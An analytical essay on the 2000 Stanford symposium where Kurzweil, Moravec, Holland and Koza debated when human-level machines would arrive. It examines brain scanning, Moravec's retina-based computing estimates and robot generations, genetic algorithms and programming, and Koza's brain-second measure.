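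The next step would be to work out what each region of the brain computes and write a program that computes the same thing. Kurzweil's best example was Lloyd Watts's model of human hearing. Watts used what was known about particular types of neuron and their connections to reproduce five parallel pathways of sound processing. His program ran in real time, could locate and identify sounds, and had many of the properties of human hearing. Kurzweil added that efficient simulations of this kind need about a thousandth of the computation that the neurons they replace could theoretically perform.

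Kurzweil argued that recovering the brain's design was manageable because the human genome holds only about a billion bytes of information, most of it redundant. The brain's initial design must therefore fit into roughly a hundred million bytes, about the size of Microsoft Word at the time. This is good evidence that the brain repeats the same structures many times, but weaker evidence that anyone can recover the design from a finished brain, because a genome only produces a brain with the help of living cells and years of growth. Kurzweil estimated that experience then makes the brain more than ten million times as complex.

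He also liked to compare the project with the sequencing of the human genome. Critics initially pointed out that sequencing would take thousands of years at the existing speed, but the machines improved exponentially and the work finished on time. The comparison works for scanning the brain, but it doesn't show that understanding will advance as quickly. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), Kurzweil said that researchers had most of the raw data of the genome but hadn't fully reverse-engineered it. A complete brain scan could leave neuroscientists in the same position. He had graphs for the speed of scanners and the price of computers, but no comparable graph for how well people understand what they have scanned. At Stanford he also claimed that software improves exponentially, though Holland disputed this.

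As a fallback, Kurzweil (2000) suggested copying a brain, which would require researchers to know how neurons work locally but not how the parts add up to a mind. He imagined a scan of his own brain running in a neural computer in 2035. As evidence that artificial neurons could be good enough, he cited a San Diego experiment in which researchers connected electronic neurons to the neurons of spiny lobsters. The mixed network settled into the same kind of stable pattern as an all-biological one. This result supports the model of those particular neurons, but a human brain has a hundred billion neurons of many types, and a copy would also have to record how strongly each one affects its neighbours.

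The language models that changed Hofstadter's mind got their abilities by training on text, not from brain scans. Their neural networks are based on a very simplified idea of the neuron. Kurzweil had mentioned something like this as another possibility. He expected computers to read and understand documents on their own during the 2010s, and then to read all the world's literature. He deserves some credit for that, but he called brain scanning the "most compelling" route and spent far longer on it. Even if human-level AI arrives near the date he predicted, he will have been largely wrong about how it came about.

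### What "spiritual" meant

In the 1999 book, Kurzweil described spiritual experience as a feeling of "transcending one's everyday physical and mortal bounds". He also counted plain consciousness as spiritual, so the word covers ordinary experiences, such as eating breakfast, as well as meditation. One member of the Stanford audience remembered him saying several times that communicating with intelligent machines could be a spiritual experience for people.

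Kurzweil expected spiritual machines because he expected machines to copy the human brain. He argued that a machine whose processes are effectively the same as a person's will behave like that person, and so will claim to have the same emotional and spiritual experiences. In Scientific American he accepted that such claims wouldn't prove the machine was conscious, because no objective test can settle that. He predicted that people would believe the machines anyway, joking that they'll "get mad if we don't."

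Events can confirm or refute the prediction that machines will talk convincingly about their inner lives and that many people will believe them. Whether the machines really have inner lives is a separate question, and the amount of computing a dollar buys, however large, is not evidence either way. The argument from copying is also weaker for machines that were not copied from a brain, such as the language models that Brooks and Hofstadter discussed.

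### Water in a stream

Several people at the symposium spoke of consciousness as a pattern that could exist in any suitable material. The audience member who reported this recalled a comparison to a pattern in a river, which can last a long time although the water is always changing. He or she couldn't remember whether Kurzweil or Moravec had made the comparison, but Kurzweil is more likely, because he used the same image in his 2001 essay.

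A person's body continually replaces its atoms with others from food, water and air, yet the person remains the same. Kurzweil inferred that a person's identity depends on how the atoms are arranged and not on which atoms they are, just as a stream rushing past rocks keeps its shape while the water in it changes. If that's right, nothing about silicon rules out a mind, and the same pattern could in principle continue in a computer.

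Kurzweil then raised two difficulties for his own view. Suppose someone scans him in his sleep, starts up a copy and tells him that his old brain is no longer needed. The copy has his pattern, but he would object because he still exists. Suppose instead that surgeons replace his neurons with electronic ones a few at a time. After each operation he feels like himself, and his friends agree that he is. But the result is the same as if they had copied him and then destroyed the original. If that would kill him, it's hard to see why gradual replacement wouldn't, yet ordinary life also replaces his atoms bit by bit. He left the puzzle unsolved.

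Even an exact copy of someone's mind might be a different person, which is a serious problem for anyone hoping to live forever by uploading. This weakens the forecast of intelligent machines much less, because a machine can have a mind without being the continuation of any particular person.

Moravec went further and, according to the same audience member, suggested that consciousness might be an interpretation of a pattern, so that someone who knew what to look for could perhaps find conscious patterns in rocks. The idea is that the atoms in a rock pass through an enormous number of states, and that with a complicated enough codebook, one could match those states, in order, to the successive states of a thinking brain. Nothing about the rock would show that this reading was wrong.

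To write the codebook, you would already need to know every state of the brain in order, so the rock contributes none of the thinking. The rock also fails to match the brain when circumstances change. If somebody asked the person a different question, the brain would go into different states and give a different answer, but the rock would not respond. A defender of the pattern view can therefore insist that the right pattern includes how a system would respond, which excludes rocks but leaves room for computers. Without some such restriction, Moravec's suggestion would make Kurzweil's forecast almost pointless, because ordinary rocks would already be conscious and nobody would need 2 × 10^16 calculations per second to get a conscious machine.

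### The dates he kept

In his 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil kept 2029 as the year when computers would reach human-level intelligence. He repeated that date in Barcelona in March 2025, along with 2045 for the "singularity", which he defined as the point when people expand their intelligence a millionfold by merging with machines. He now considered 2045 conservative. He had once expected tiny robots in the brain by 2030, but now expected them in the 2030s.

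In the same talk, in *Ray Kurzweil*, he recalled that his prediction had led Stanford to hold a conference in 2000, attended by several hundred AI experts. He said about 80 per cent agreed that human-level AI would come but thought it would take a hundred years, and he alone expected it by 2029. He was probably thinking of Hofstadter's symposium, but his description doesn't match it very well. The audience was the general public, and Moravec was nearly as optimistic as Kurzweil. In organism.earth's transcript, Moravec gives his robots "thirty, forty years even" to develop and says all the speakers have been using about that time scale.

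## Moravec's path from robot vacuum cleaners to human-level machines

Moravec's timetable was close to Kurzweil's, but his plan started with commercial robots instead of brain scanning. He wanted companies to sell robots that did simple jobs, use the income to build slightly better ones, and continue until the robots could do anything a person can. After a short reply to Joy, he spent the rest of his talk on this plan. He called robotics the "underdog" because biotechnology and nanotechnology were further along.

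One advantage of the plan is that nobody has to understand intelligence first. Animal minds evolved in small steps, each good enough for the animals to survive, and Moravec thought robots could improve the same way as long as each model was good enough to sell. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, quantified the parallel by comparing the memory of large computers with the number of neurons in the largest nervous systems of each era. Computers had grown about as much in each decade as nervous systems had in each hundred million years, so he concluded that engineers were repeating the evolution of mind ten million times faster. But this compares only sizes, so it doesn't show that a computer with as many bits as a mouse has neurons can do what a mouse does.

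### Five hours to cross a room

Moravec's starting point was the Stanford Cart, a robot about the size of a card table that he had programmed for his doctorate. In 1979 it took five hours to cross a cluttered room. It carried a television camera and had a radio link to a mainframe that ran at about 1 MIPS. At each stop the camera slid sideways and took nine pictures. Nearby objects shifted more between pictures than distant ones, so the program could work out how far away things were. It then planned a path around them, drove the Cart about a metre and started again.

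In the talk, Moravec said that the Cart had covered thirty metres. That figure is probably too high, because in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980) he reported full runs of about twenty metres, at three to five metres an hour.

Moravec described the Cart's failures frankly in his thesis. It always detected chairs, but it missed obstacles made of plain white cardboard about half the time, because the program needed contrasting detail to recognise the same spot in different pictures. Outdoors, the program used the edges of shadows as landmarks, but the Cart was so slow that the shadows shifted by up to half a metre between moves. As a result, the program lost track of the Cart's position, recorded the same obstacles in two places and wrongly treated a clear path as blocked. After Moravec restarted the program, the Cart drove into a cardboard icosahedron.

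A faster computer would have helped with the shadows. But when Moravec made a modest change to the program and ran it again on the outdoor pictures, almost all the positioning errors disappeared. So at least some of the Cart's trouble came from its software, which he could fix without a faster computer.

### Why the early robots sold poorly

Companies had been selling mobile robots for decades, but in his December 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec estimated that only about 10,000 were at work worldwide. Most followed wires under factory floors, and installing the wires cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Later models used markers on the walls, but a specialist had to program every route and come back whenever the customer wanted to change one. Moravec told the Stanford audience that for floor cleaning, it was much cheaper to pay somebody the minimum wage to push a cleaning machine.

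The robots also had to be very reliable. Customers rejected machines that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. In Moravec's experience, a robot had to work for about six months without trouble before buyers would tolerate a breakdown.

By 2000, research robots could map a building themselves, which would remove the need for a specialist. But their maps were two-dimensional, and the robots got lost or stuck about once a day. Different places often looked the same on a flat map, and a robot that scanned at only one height could miss an obstacle above or below that height.

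Moravec's solution was a three-dimensional map. His program divided a room into millions of small cells and collected evidence about whether each was empty or occupied. Moravec compared its map with the Cart's. Both programs used about twenty sets of pictures, but the Cart's map had a few dozen points, while the new one had about 100,000 occupied cells and looked like a fuzzy photograph. The new program ran on a computer with a thousand times the speed and memory of the Cart's.

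This was his best demonstration of what faster computers could do. At 1,000 MIPS the program could process about one view a second, enough for a robot moving slowly indoors. Better programming had also helped a good deal, since in 1992 he had found ways to do three-dimensional mapping with a hundredth of the computation. He expected robots with these maps to run for months between failures, but this was still an estimate when he spoke, and nobody had yet sold a robot that could do it.

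### Four generations of universal robot

The first home product would be a vacuum cleaner. Once unpacked and switched on, it would explore the house and build a map. It would then clean when nobody was home and return to a docking station to recharge and empty itself. A person would only have to empty the station's dustbin about once a month. Larger robots with arms would follow, to fetch things, put them away and scrub surfaces.

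Moravec thought these machines would lead, perhaps as soon as 2010, to a "universal robot", which could do many different chores if its owner loaded the right programs. He described four generations of this robot. The table adds the computing power he gave for each. He didn't name an animal for the third generation in the talk, so the monkey also comes from the article.

| Generation | What it adds | Comparison | MIPS |
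|---|---|---|---|
| First | Application programs for simple chores | Lizard | 5,000 |
| Second | Conditioned learning | Mouse | 100,000 |
| Third | A simulation of the world | Monkey | 5 million |
| Fourth | Abstract reasoning | Human | 100 million |

A first-generation robot does only what its program covers, so it gets stuck at a closed door if the program has no instructions for one.

The second generation, maybe ten years later, has several ways of doing each step, such as gripping a handle from above or from below. Built-in modules send it a good signal when, for example, it finishes quickly, and a bad one when it hits something. It gradually uses whatever has worked more often. The owner can also tell it not to do something, which counts as a bad signal.

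Learning this way is slow, because the robot has to make each mistake before it can avoid it. The third generation therefore rehearses its actions in a simulation first. The simulation covers how objects behave, what they are called, what they are for, and how people feel about things, so that the robot can avoid annoying them. Moravec's example was a robot that knows you like to watch *The X-Files*. When a prediction is wrong, the robot corrects the simulation. You could have a simple conversation with such a robot about its plans for the day, but it would understand nothing outside the house.

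The fourth generation adds a program that reasons about general ideas and tests them in the simulation. Moravec compared this to a geometry program from 1959, which checked a statement against particular diagrams before trying to prove it. If a plan fails in the simulation, the robot detects that its reasoning is flawed.

Moravec allowed thirty to forty years for the whole sequence. The order is sensible because each generation builds on the last. The final step is the least convincing. A simulation of a house can test a plan for cleaning the kitchen, but it's much less obvious how it would help a robot write a novel or prove a theorem.

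### The retina and the guppy

To match computers with animals, Moravec needed a piece of nervous system whose job a computer could already do. He chose the retina, the layer at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it well and robots needed to do much the same thing. Moravec's calculation goes as follows:

1. The retina looks for edges and movement in about a million small patches of the image, ten times a second. That makes 10 million detections a second.
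2. An efficient robot vision program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, which comes to a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The part of the retina that does this work weighs about 0.02 grams. A human brain weighs 1,500 grams, or 75,000 times as much.
4. A computer would therefore need 75 million MIPS to do the work of a human brain. He rounded this up to 100 million.

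The same figures give 50,000 MIPS per gram of nervous tissue. *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003) puts a guppy's brain at 0.01 grams, which gives 500 MIPS, close enough to 1,000 for a calculation this rough. Moravec told the audience that he had worked hard to find an animal "just the right size", so he had picked the guppy for its brain's weight rather than its abilities.

Moravec's figures for the other animals are less consistent. He gave 50,000 MIPS for a gram of tissue, which he described as a rat's brain, but called for 100,000 MIPS for a robot like a mouse, whose brain is smaller.

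The result also depends on how one scales up from the retina to the whole brain. Moravec (2004) explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he first scaled by neuron count, which gave 10 million MIPS. He later scaled by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this made the estimate ten times larger. He called scaling from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

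### Does equal computing power mean equal ability?

More recent work on the retina suggests Moravec's starting figure may be too low. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020) records a grant-maker's interview with a Stanford neurobiologist who builds neural networks that predict when the retina's output cells fire. His network needs about 20 billion arithmetic operations a second to predict one cell, but only about 22 billion for 2,500 cells, because the predictions share most of the computation. Scaling that up to a million cells gives about 9 trillion operations a second, or 9,000 times Moravec's figure.

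The comparison is a little unfair to Moravec, who only wanted a program that did the retina's job, while Baccus was trying to reproduce the cells' actual responses. Baccus thought a simpler network could probably do this. Even if the higher figure is right, yearly doubling would make up the difference in about thirteen years.

The rest of the brain also differs from the retina in more than size. Signals in the retina mostly travel in one direction, but in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, many also travel back. A cortical neuron can have tens of thousands of inputs. When the interviewer asked whether the retina and the cortex need similar amounts of computing per neuron, Baccus said "maybe." Partly because of these differences, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives less weight to estimates based on the retina than to estimates based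 on how neurons work.

If Moravec's numbers are exactly right, a 1,000-MIPS computer with the right program can do what a guppy's brain does. Real guppies can learn. *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) discusses an experiment in which female guppies bred for large brains did better at a learning task than females bred for small ones. But Moravec's robots don't learn from rewards until the second generation, at 100,000 MIPS, so by his own account a robot could have five times a guppy's computing power and still lack this basic ability.

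Moravec could reply that the animals only show what is possible at each level of computing power, and that the first robots would leave out learning for practical reasons. That's reasonable, but it means that we can't predict a robot's abilities from its MIPS without also forecasting its software.

Moravec argued that robotics had made so little progress because computers were hopelessly slow, and that the programs improved once the computers did. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) lists what vision programs had achieved at each speed. At 1 MIPS they could follow a white line, at 100 MIPS they could follow a road, and at 1,000 MIPS they could form a rough three-dimensional picture. AI researchers had been stuck at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because computers got cheaper in those years while the power of each machine stayed about the same.

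Moravec recalled that his doctoral adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and that AI was only waiting for some theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". In *Ripples and Puddles*, an essay from the month of the symposium, Moravec allowed that this was plausible for reasoning but called it "preposterous" for sensing. Eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second, more than the early computers could read. He was surely right that vision needs a fast computer, but this doesn't show that speed is enough.

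In Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange about the paper, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress depended on the speed of a typical researcher's computer. If it did, one could speed up AI by firing most of the researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. Moravec later wrote that robotics might have developed sooner on supercomputers, but there would have been no point, because a robot's computer could only replace a driver worth perhaps $10 an hour, while a supercomputer cost at least $500 an hour. His answer explains why nobody tried it, but leaves open how far those researchers would have got.

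Moravec also used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. He rated Deep Blue's chess chips at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the human brain. Since Deep Blue and Kasparov played about equally well, he found it plausible that Kasparov could use about a thirtieth of his brainpower on chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, so Moravec could have made the same argument if the chips had come out at a hundredth of a brain.

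Moravec said he would be proved wrong if robots still couldn't manage some human or animal skill after they had enough computing power to match the whole brain. By 2020, according to Carlsmith, a chip that cost about $10,000 could do around 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. That equals Moravec's 100 million MIPS, which on his scale is enough for a fourth-generation robot. Carlsmith thought that even ten times as much was only "more likely than not" to be enough, and then only with the right software, which might be very hard to create. The lack of software isn't quite the missing principle Moravec had in mind, since the software could still be written, but matching his estimate of the brain's speed had not been enough.

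### The robots people bought

At Stanford, Moravec predicted that industrial vehicles with three-dimensional maps would appear within five years and sell in the hundreds of thousands. The vacuum cleaner would follow before 2010. *Robots*, a set of his slides, gives similar dates, with large industrial markets in 2005 and the home cleaner in 2010.

Robot vacuum cleaners arrived early. By October 2003, Moravec could report that several were on sale and that customers seemed to like them, especially the Roomba. But at $200, the Roomba can't have been the machine he had described. He estimated that the computers, cameras and other sensors for his three-dimensional maps still cost several thousand dollars per robot, and would take up to ten years to reach consumer prices.

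The industrial vehicles came more slowly. In February 2003 Moravec and Scott Friedman founded Seegrid to build them. Its first product was to be a self-driving cart. A customer would push it through a building once, stopping to label the important places, and it would then find its own way between them. In October the cart was still about a year from sale, which made hundreds of thousands of vehicles by 2005 very unlikely. Meanwhile, other companies were bringing out vehicles that navigated with laser scanners and flat maps, which Moravec conceded were the best solution available at the time.

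The home robot came first, although Moravec's plan was for industrial robots to pay for it. This is a problem for the idea that markets will push robots up the evolutionary ladder. Buyers wanted a cheap cleaner, and a company can often do better by making the same robot for less than by making it smarter. Moravec had already seen this happen with computers, which got cheaper for thirty years while AI researchers kept working with 1 MIPS machines.

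Moravec also pushed back his later dates. In December 2000, he still expected the first universal robots by about 2010. Less than three years later, he gave 2020, with the mouse-like generation in about thirty years and the human-like one in perhaps fifty. He had doubled his estimate of the computing power the first generation would need, from 5,000 to 10,000 MIPS. But by his own figures computers doubled in power every year, so the higher requirement explains only one year of the ten-year delay.

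## Holland and Koza on why faster computers are not enough

Holland and Koza had both spent years getting computers to solve problems by a kind of evolution. Both expected human-level machines to take much longer than Kurzweil and Moravec predicted, but for different reasons. Holland thought nobody had a good enough theory of intelligence, and that faster chips wouldn't lead to one. Koza thought faster chips helped a great deal, but that evolving a mind would take far more computing power than anyone had.

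### How a genetic algorithm works

Suppose you are going camping and can carry 10 kilograms. You have six things you might take, and you have given each a value:

| Item | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 4 kg | 10 |
| Stove | 2 kg | 5 |
| Food | 3 kg | 8 |
| Rope | 3 kg | 2 |
| Book | 1 kg | 1 |
| Camera | 2 kg | 4 |

To use a genetic algorithm, you write each possible load as six digits, one for each item in order, with 1 for "take it" and 0 for "leave it". The computer makes up a few loads at random. It scores each by the total value of its contents, or gives it zero if it's too heavy. The loads are the population:

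| Load | Contents | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110100 | Tent, stove, rope | 9 kg | 17 |
| 001010 | Food, book | 4 kg | 9 |
| 000110 | Rope, book | 4 kg | 3 |
| 101101 | Tent, food, rope, camera | 12 kg | 0 |

The next step is selection, in which the computer picks parents. Loads with higher scores are more likely to be picked. Suppose it picks the first two. It then recombines them by cutting both after the second digit and swapping the ends. The start of the first load (11) and the end of the second (1010) make 111010, which is the tent, stove, food and book. That load weighs exactly 10 kilograms and scores 24, the best possible. The other child, 000100, is just a rope. It scores 2 and probably won't be picked as a parent.

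This example succeeds in one generation, but a real run rarely does, so the computer repeats the process for many generations. It also flips a digit at random now and then. This is called mutation, and it can bring back an item that every load has lost.

With six items you could try all 64 loads, but with a hundred there are more than 10^30, too many for any computer to try. A genetic algorithm tests a tiny fraction of them, mostly new combinations of pieces from loads that already did well. It often finds a very good answer, but it can't guarantee the best one.

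Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, traces the general idea to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1948 that one might reach machine intelligence by a "genetical or evolutionary search". Turing didn't envisage a population or anything like sexual recombination, both of which appear in Holland's 1975 book, *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*.

### Evolving programs and circuits

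Koza kept Holland's cycle but changed the members of the evolving population to computer programs. He defined this method, genetic programming, in *Genetic Programming* (Koza, 1997).

A formula is a very small program. Suppose you want one that gives 1, 3 and 7 when x is 0, 1 and 2, and you score each formula by its total error. The formula x·x + 1 gives 1, 2 and 5, an error of 3. The formula 2·(x + 1) gives 2, 4 and 6, also an error of 3. The computer takes the piece (x + 1) from the second formula and puts it in place of the 1 in the first. The result, x·x + (x + 1), gives exactly 1, 3 and 7. Because the pieces can be any size, the programs can grow, which the six-digit loads couldn't do.

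Koza evolved electrical circuits in much the same way. Each program was a set of instructions for adding and connecting components such as transistors and capacitors. Simulation software calculated how the finished circuit would behave, and the score measured how closely that matched what the engineer had asked for.

One of his targets was a low-pass filter, a circuit that lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. The best circuit in the random first generation had only one working component, a capacitor that sent some of the signal to ground. This filtered the signal slightly, which was enough for later generations to improve on. The best circuit of the run was a ladder with seven rungs, each with a capacitor and an inductor. It infringed a patent that George Campbell obtained in 1917.

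Koza found that runs often started this simply. A random circuit with many parts hardly ever works, because all the parts have to suit each other. Evolution has to begin with one or two useful parts and add the others later.

### Has software kept up with the chips?

Holland's main complaint at Stanford, as quoted by Slashdot, was that "progress in software has not followed Moore's law." According to Kaplan's notes in Ceptual Institute's collection, Holland saw nothing close to a doubling of what software could do every eighteen months, a rate that would have made software about a million times better in thirty years.

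During the panel discussion, Holland asked Joy how much progress there had been in operating systems in the past thirty years. An operating system is the software that runs a computer's other programs and divides memory and processor time among them. Joy, who had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, answered that "the function of an operating system is fixed."

This is a reasonable defence of operating systems. If the job stays the same, we shouldn't expect the software to do a million times more of it. But it doesn't help Kurzweil, who needed software to become enormously more capable. It also suggests that much of the extra speed of new computers went into running the same kind of software faster.

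When Holland asked Kurzweil why he thought software was improving exponentially too, Kurzweil mentioned only better tools for writing and testing programs, according to one listener.

Better tools help, but they would have to keep improving at an extraordinary rate to support Kurzweil's claim. Suppose a new set of tools lets a programmer do a week's work in a day. That would be an impressive fivefold or sevenfold gain, but chips that double in speed every eighteen months gain as much in about four years. To keep up, the tools would have to bring another gain of that size every four years, indefinitely. And if the idea for the program is missing, faster programming won't supply it.

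Part of the difficulty is that software has no obvious unit of measurement. Anyone can count the transistors on a chip, but it's hard to say what it would mean for an operating system to be twice as good. That made it hard for Kurzweil to show that software in general was improving exponentially, or for Holland to show otherwise.

Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer who was not on the panel, took up the same question soon after Joy's article came out. In *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge, he wrote that he saw no evidence that Moore's law would improve computers fast enough to overcome software's problems without new and unforeseen ideas. He asked whether software was unwieldy only because people made mistakes or because of the nature of software itself. He considered this the most important question about humanity's future if Kurzweil's and Moravec's scenarios were at all credible.

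Lanier suspected that systems which can change quickly can't change very much. Germs soon become resistant to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. A programmer can write a small program for a web page quickly, but it will look much like other small programs written in a hurry. The layers underneath that change slowly, such as the operating system, usually determine what the whole system is like. Lanier offered this only as "metaphorical support", and a few examples can't show that it's a general law. But the idea does give a reason to doubt that faster chips would eventually turn a fast-learning program on an ordinary computer into a mind.

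### One more line on a Go board

Holland next argued from board games. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. According to Slashdot, Holland said that Go has about 10^30 times as many positions as chess, and that adding rows and columns increases the number of positions exponentially, which cancels out any exponential gain in computer speed.

The figure of 10^30 is far too low. In 2016 the computer scientist John Tromp finished an exact count of the legal positions on a standard Go board, which came to about 2 × 10^170. Nobody has an exact count for chess, but the usual estimates are between about 10^43 and 10^47. Go therefore has more than 10^120 times as many positions as chess, which would have strengthened Holland's argument. He may have misremembered the number, or the summary may misreport what he said.

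Each point on a Go board is empty, black or white. A standard board has 361 points, and one with an extra line in each direction has 400. The 39 extra points multiply the number of arrangements by 3^39, or about 4 × 10^18. Computers would have to double in speed about 62 times to make up for that. At the Moore's law rate of one doubling every eighteen months, this would take about 93 years, nearly the whole century.

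But this applies only to a computer that examines every position, and nobody plays Go like that. A good human player could move to a 20-by-20 board and hardly notice the difference. Even Deep Blue examined only a tiny fraction of possible chess positions. So Holland's argument shows that speed alone won't solve a problem like this and that programmers need a way to ignore nearly all the possibilities, but it doesn't show how long they'll take to find one.

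Computers did not beat a top Go player until March 2016, almost sixteen years after the symposium, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest promising moves and judge positions, so it had to examine only a very small share of the possibilities.

### Lizards and walking robots

According to Kaplan's notes, Holland also said that the problems a lizard faces are much more complicated than chess or Go. In chess, the whole board is visible, the rules never change and there is no doubt about who has won. A lizard has to find insects, avoid birds and keep itself at the right temperature, with no list of legal moves and only a partial view of what's going on.

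Moravec blamed robots' difficulties with moving and seeing mainly on slow computers. His own figures weaken this explanation a little. He rated Deep Blue's chess chips at 600 times the computing power that his lizard-like robots needed, yet engineers built a world-class chess machine before anyone built a robot that could live like a lizard. He could fairly answer that Deep Blue's chips were useful only for chess, but a lizard-like robot in 2000 would then have lacked a suitable program as well as a fast computer.

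An audience member brought up a robot that could walk with just twelve transistors. He may have had in mind Mark Tilden, who built very simple walking machines at Los Alamos. The robot used analog feedback, so its circuits responded continuously to the push and pull on its legs instead of calculating each step. Researchers using digital computers with many MIPS had found walking extremely hard.

Moravec seems to have replied that digital nanocomputers would probably be cheaper in the end, even if they were very complex. That may be true, but nobody had nanocomputers in 2000, and the walking robot already existed. The example supports Holland because, for at least one problem, a good idea had been more useful than an enormous increase in speed. It doesn't show how many other problems have such a neat solution, and nobody has found a comparably simple circuit that can hold a conversation.

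### What should the score measure?

Evolution in a computer needs a fitness function, which scores the candidates, and an environment in which to test them. Holland said it's often unclear what either should be, and gave the example of evolving an ecosystem. Of his objections, this one came most directly from his own work.

In the camping example, the score is easy to write down, but a careless choice of score would still spoil the result. If you scored each load by the number of items, the algorithm might select the stove, rope, book and camera, leaving you with nothing to eat or sleep in.

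The problem is worse in an ecosystem because each species' fitness depends on the others. A faster rabbit is fitter only until the foxes get faster too. If you decide in advance which species should do well, you have designed much of the ecosystem yourself, but if you don't, you have no obvious way to tell whether the run is going well.

A mind is an even harder case. If you score candidates by how well they answer test questions, you may get something good only at those questions. If you score them by survival in a simulated world, that world has to be one where intelligence helps, because organisms such as bacteria survive very well without it.

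Koza's own experience supports Holland here. Koza lists the kinds of problem for which evolutionary methods are likely to work best, including those where people have "no idea how to program a solution, but where the objective is clear", and those for which good simulators exist. Circuits meet both conditions, but in 2000 nobody had a clear objective for a mind or a simulator of the world to test one in.

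Engineers later found a way around this that Holland doesn't seem to have expected. They train language models by scoring them on how well they predict the next word of a text. They improve the models by a different method from Holland's, but they still need a score, and this one is easy to state and compute. Although it doesn't measure intelligence, models trained on it learned to do many things besides predicting words.

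### Fusion power and thirty-year forecasts

Holland therefore said that the field needed strong theory. One attendee remembered him comparing machine intelligence to fusion power. Governments had spent billions on fusion over five decades, and everyone agreed that it would be very useful. Holland thought fusion researchers had made little progress because their theory wasn't good enough. He expected the same to happen with AI because people understood intelligence only slightly.

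The comparison is good evidence that money and effort don't guarantee success. But physicists knew very well why atoms fuse. They struggled to control an extremely hot gas and to build a machine that could withstand it, so even a good basic theory may leave decades of work. Engineers have also often succeeded before the theory existed. They built useful steam engines long before anyone could explain what limits an engine's efficiency.

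Language models look more like the steam engine than like fusion. The companies that built them had no strong theory of intelligence, and nobody can yet fully explain why they work as well as they do. This is strong evidence against Holland's claim that people wouldn't get far without much better theory, although he may still be right that people would need better theory to predict what such machines will do.

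He ended his talk by warning that predictions made thirty years ahead "have always proven to be wrong," as Slashdot quotes him, unless a strong theory supports them. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries in advance because they have a theory of how the moon moves. Kurzweil had a trend and an argument for why it should continue, which is a much weaker basis for a prediction.

"Always" is too strong, since Moore's law had already lasted for about thirty-five years without any theory that guaranteed it. The warning also applies to Holland's own belief that intelligent machines would come eventually, but not by 2100, because he had no strong theory of intelligence to base that forecast on. If he was right about forecasts, the sensible conclusion was that nobody knew the date, and that an early date was no easier to rule out than a late one.

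### What Koza's computers designed, and at what cost

The Ceptual Institute attendee thought Koza was the most unappreciated thinker at the symposium, because the audience was focused on the speakers whose writings had made the news. Koza was also the only one of the nine who could say how much computing particular results that rivalled human work had required.

Koza called a result "human-competitive" if it met at least one of eight conditions. For instance, it might match or improve on a patented invention, be publishable as a new scientific result, or win a contest against people. This is a much lower standard than human-level intelligence, because a program can match what one engineer did in 1917 and be unable to do anything else.

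Bennett, Koza and colleagues, in *Building a Parallel Computer System for $18,000 that Performs a Half Peta-Flop*, listed the cost of 23 runs that had produced 14 such results. They measured it in petacycles. A cycle is one tick of a processor's clock, very roughly one operation, and a petacycle is 10^15 of them. The runs in this table all used the same computer from 1995, which had 64 processors:

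| Result | Running time | Petacycles |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell's ladder filter (patented 1917) | 2.3 hours | 0.04 |
| Cauer's elliptic filter (patented 1934 and 1936) | 15 hours | 0.28 |
| Amplifier section with a Darlington circuit (patented 1953) | 18 hours | 0.32 |
| 96-decibel amplifier | 3.3 days | 1.47 |
| Real-time robot controller | 15 days | 6.79 |
| Voltage reference circuit | 26 days | 11.41 |

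The 23 runs averaged about 1.5 petacycles and three and a half days, though three runs that used much more computation raised these averages a lot. Scoring candidates takes nearly all the time in such runs. The average run tested almost 33 million candidates, and each circuit test required a simulation. Since each candidate can be tested on a different processor, adding processors speeds up the work almost in proportion.

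The best evidence that Koza hadn't built the answers into his programs comes from later work. His group had its program evolve designs to do the same jobs as six circuits that other people had patented in 2000 and 2001, and six patented lens systems. Koza reports that in each set only one of the six evolved designs infringed the patent, while the other five did the same job in a different way. If he had built in the inventors' solutions, more of the designs would probably have resembled them.

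### The brain-second: a barrier or an encouragement?

At Stanford, Koza compared these amounts of computing with the human brain. According to Kaplan's notes, he said that the brain has about 10^12 connections and that each can process information in about a millisecond, which gives 10^15 operations a second for the whole brain. He called 10^15 operations a brain-second.

10^12 is surprisingly low for the number of connections, since Kurzweil counted 10^14. Koza may have said "neurons", whose number some older estimates put as high as a trillion, and Kaplan may have written down the wrong word. If Koza had combined Kurzweil's number of connections with his own speed, he would have got 10^17 operations a second, a hundred times his result.

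A brain-second is roughly a petacycle, if a cycle counts as an operation. Kaplan recorded Koza as saying that his experiments began to produce results comparable to human performance at 1 to 3 brain-seconds. The average of 1.5 petacycles is in that range, but most of the individual runs are outside it. Fifteen of the 23 took less than one petacycle, and three took more than four.

Attendees interpreted this differently. Linksvayer understood Koza to be saying that the brain-second was a huge barrier to machine intelligence. Kaplan's notes sound more hopeful. He wrote that good results started to appear once enough computing was available. The Slashdot summary includes both points. According to it, Koza said that machines could certainly match people at tasks like circuit design, but that evolving the equivalent of a human mind would need much more computing power.

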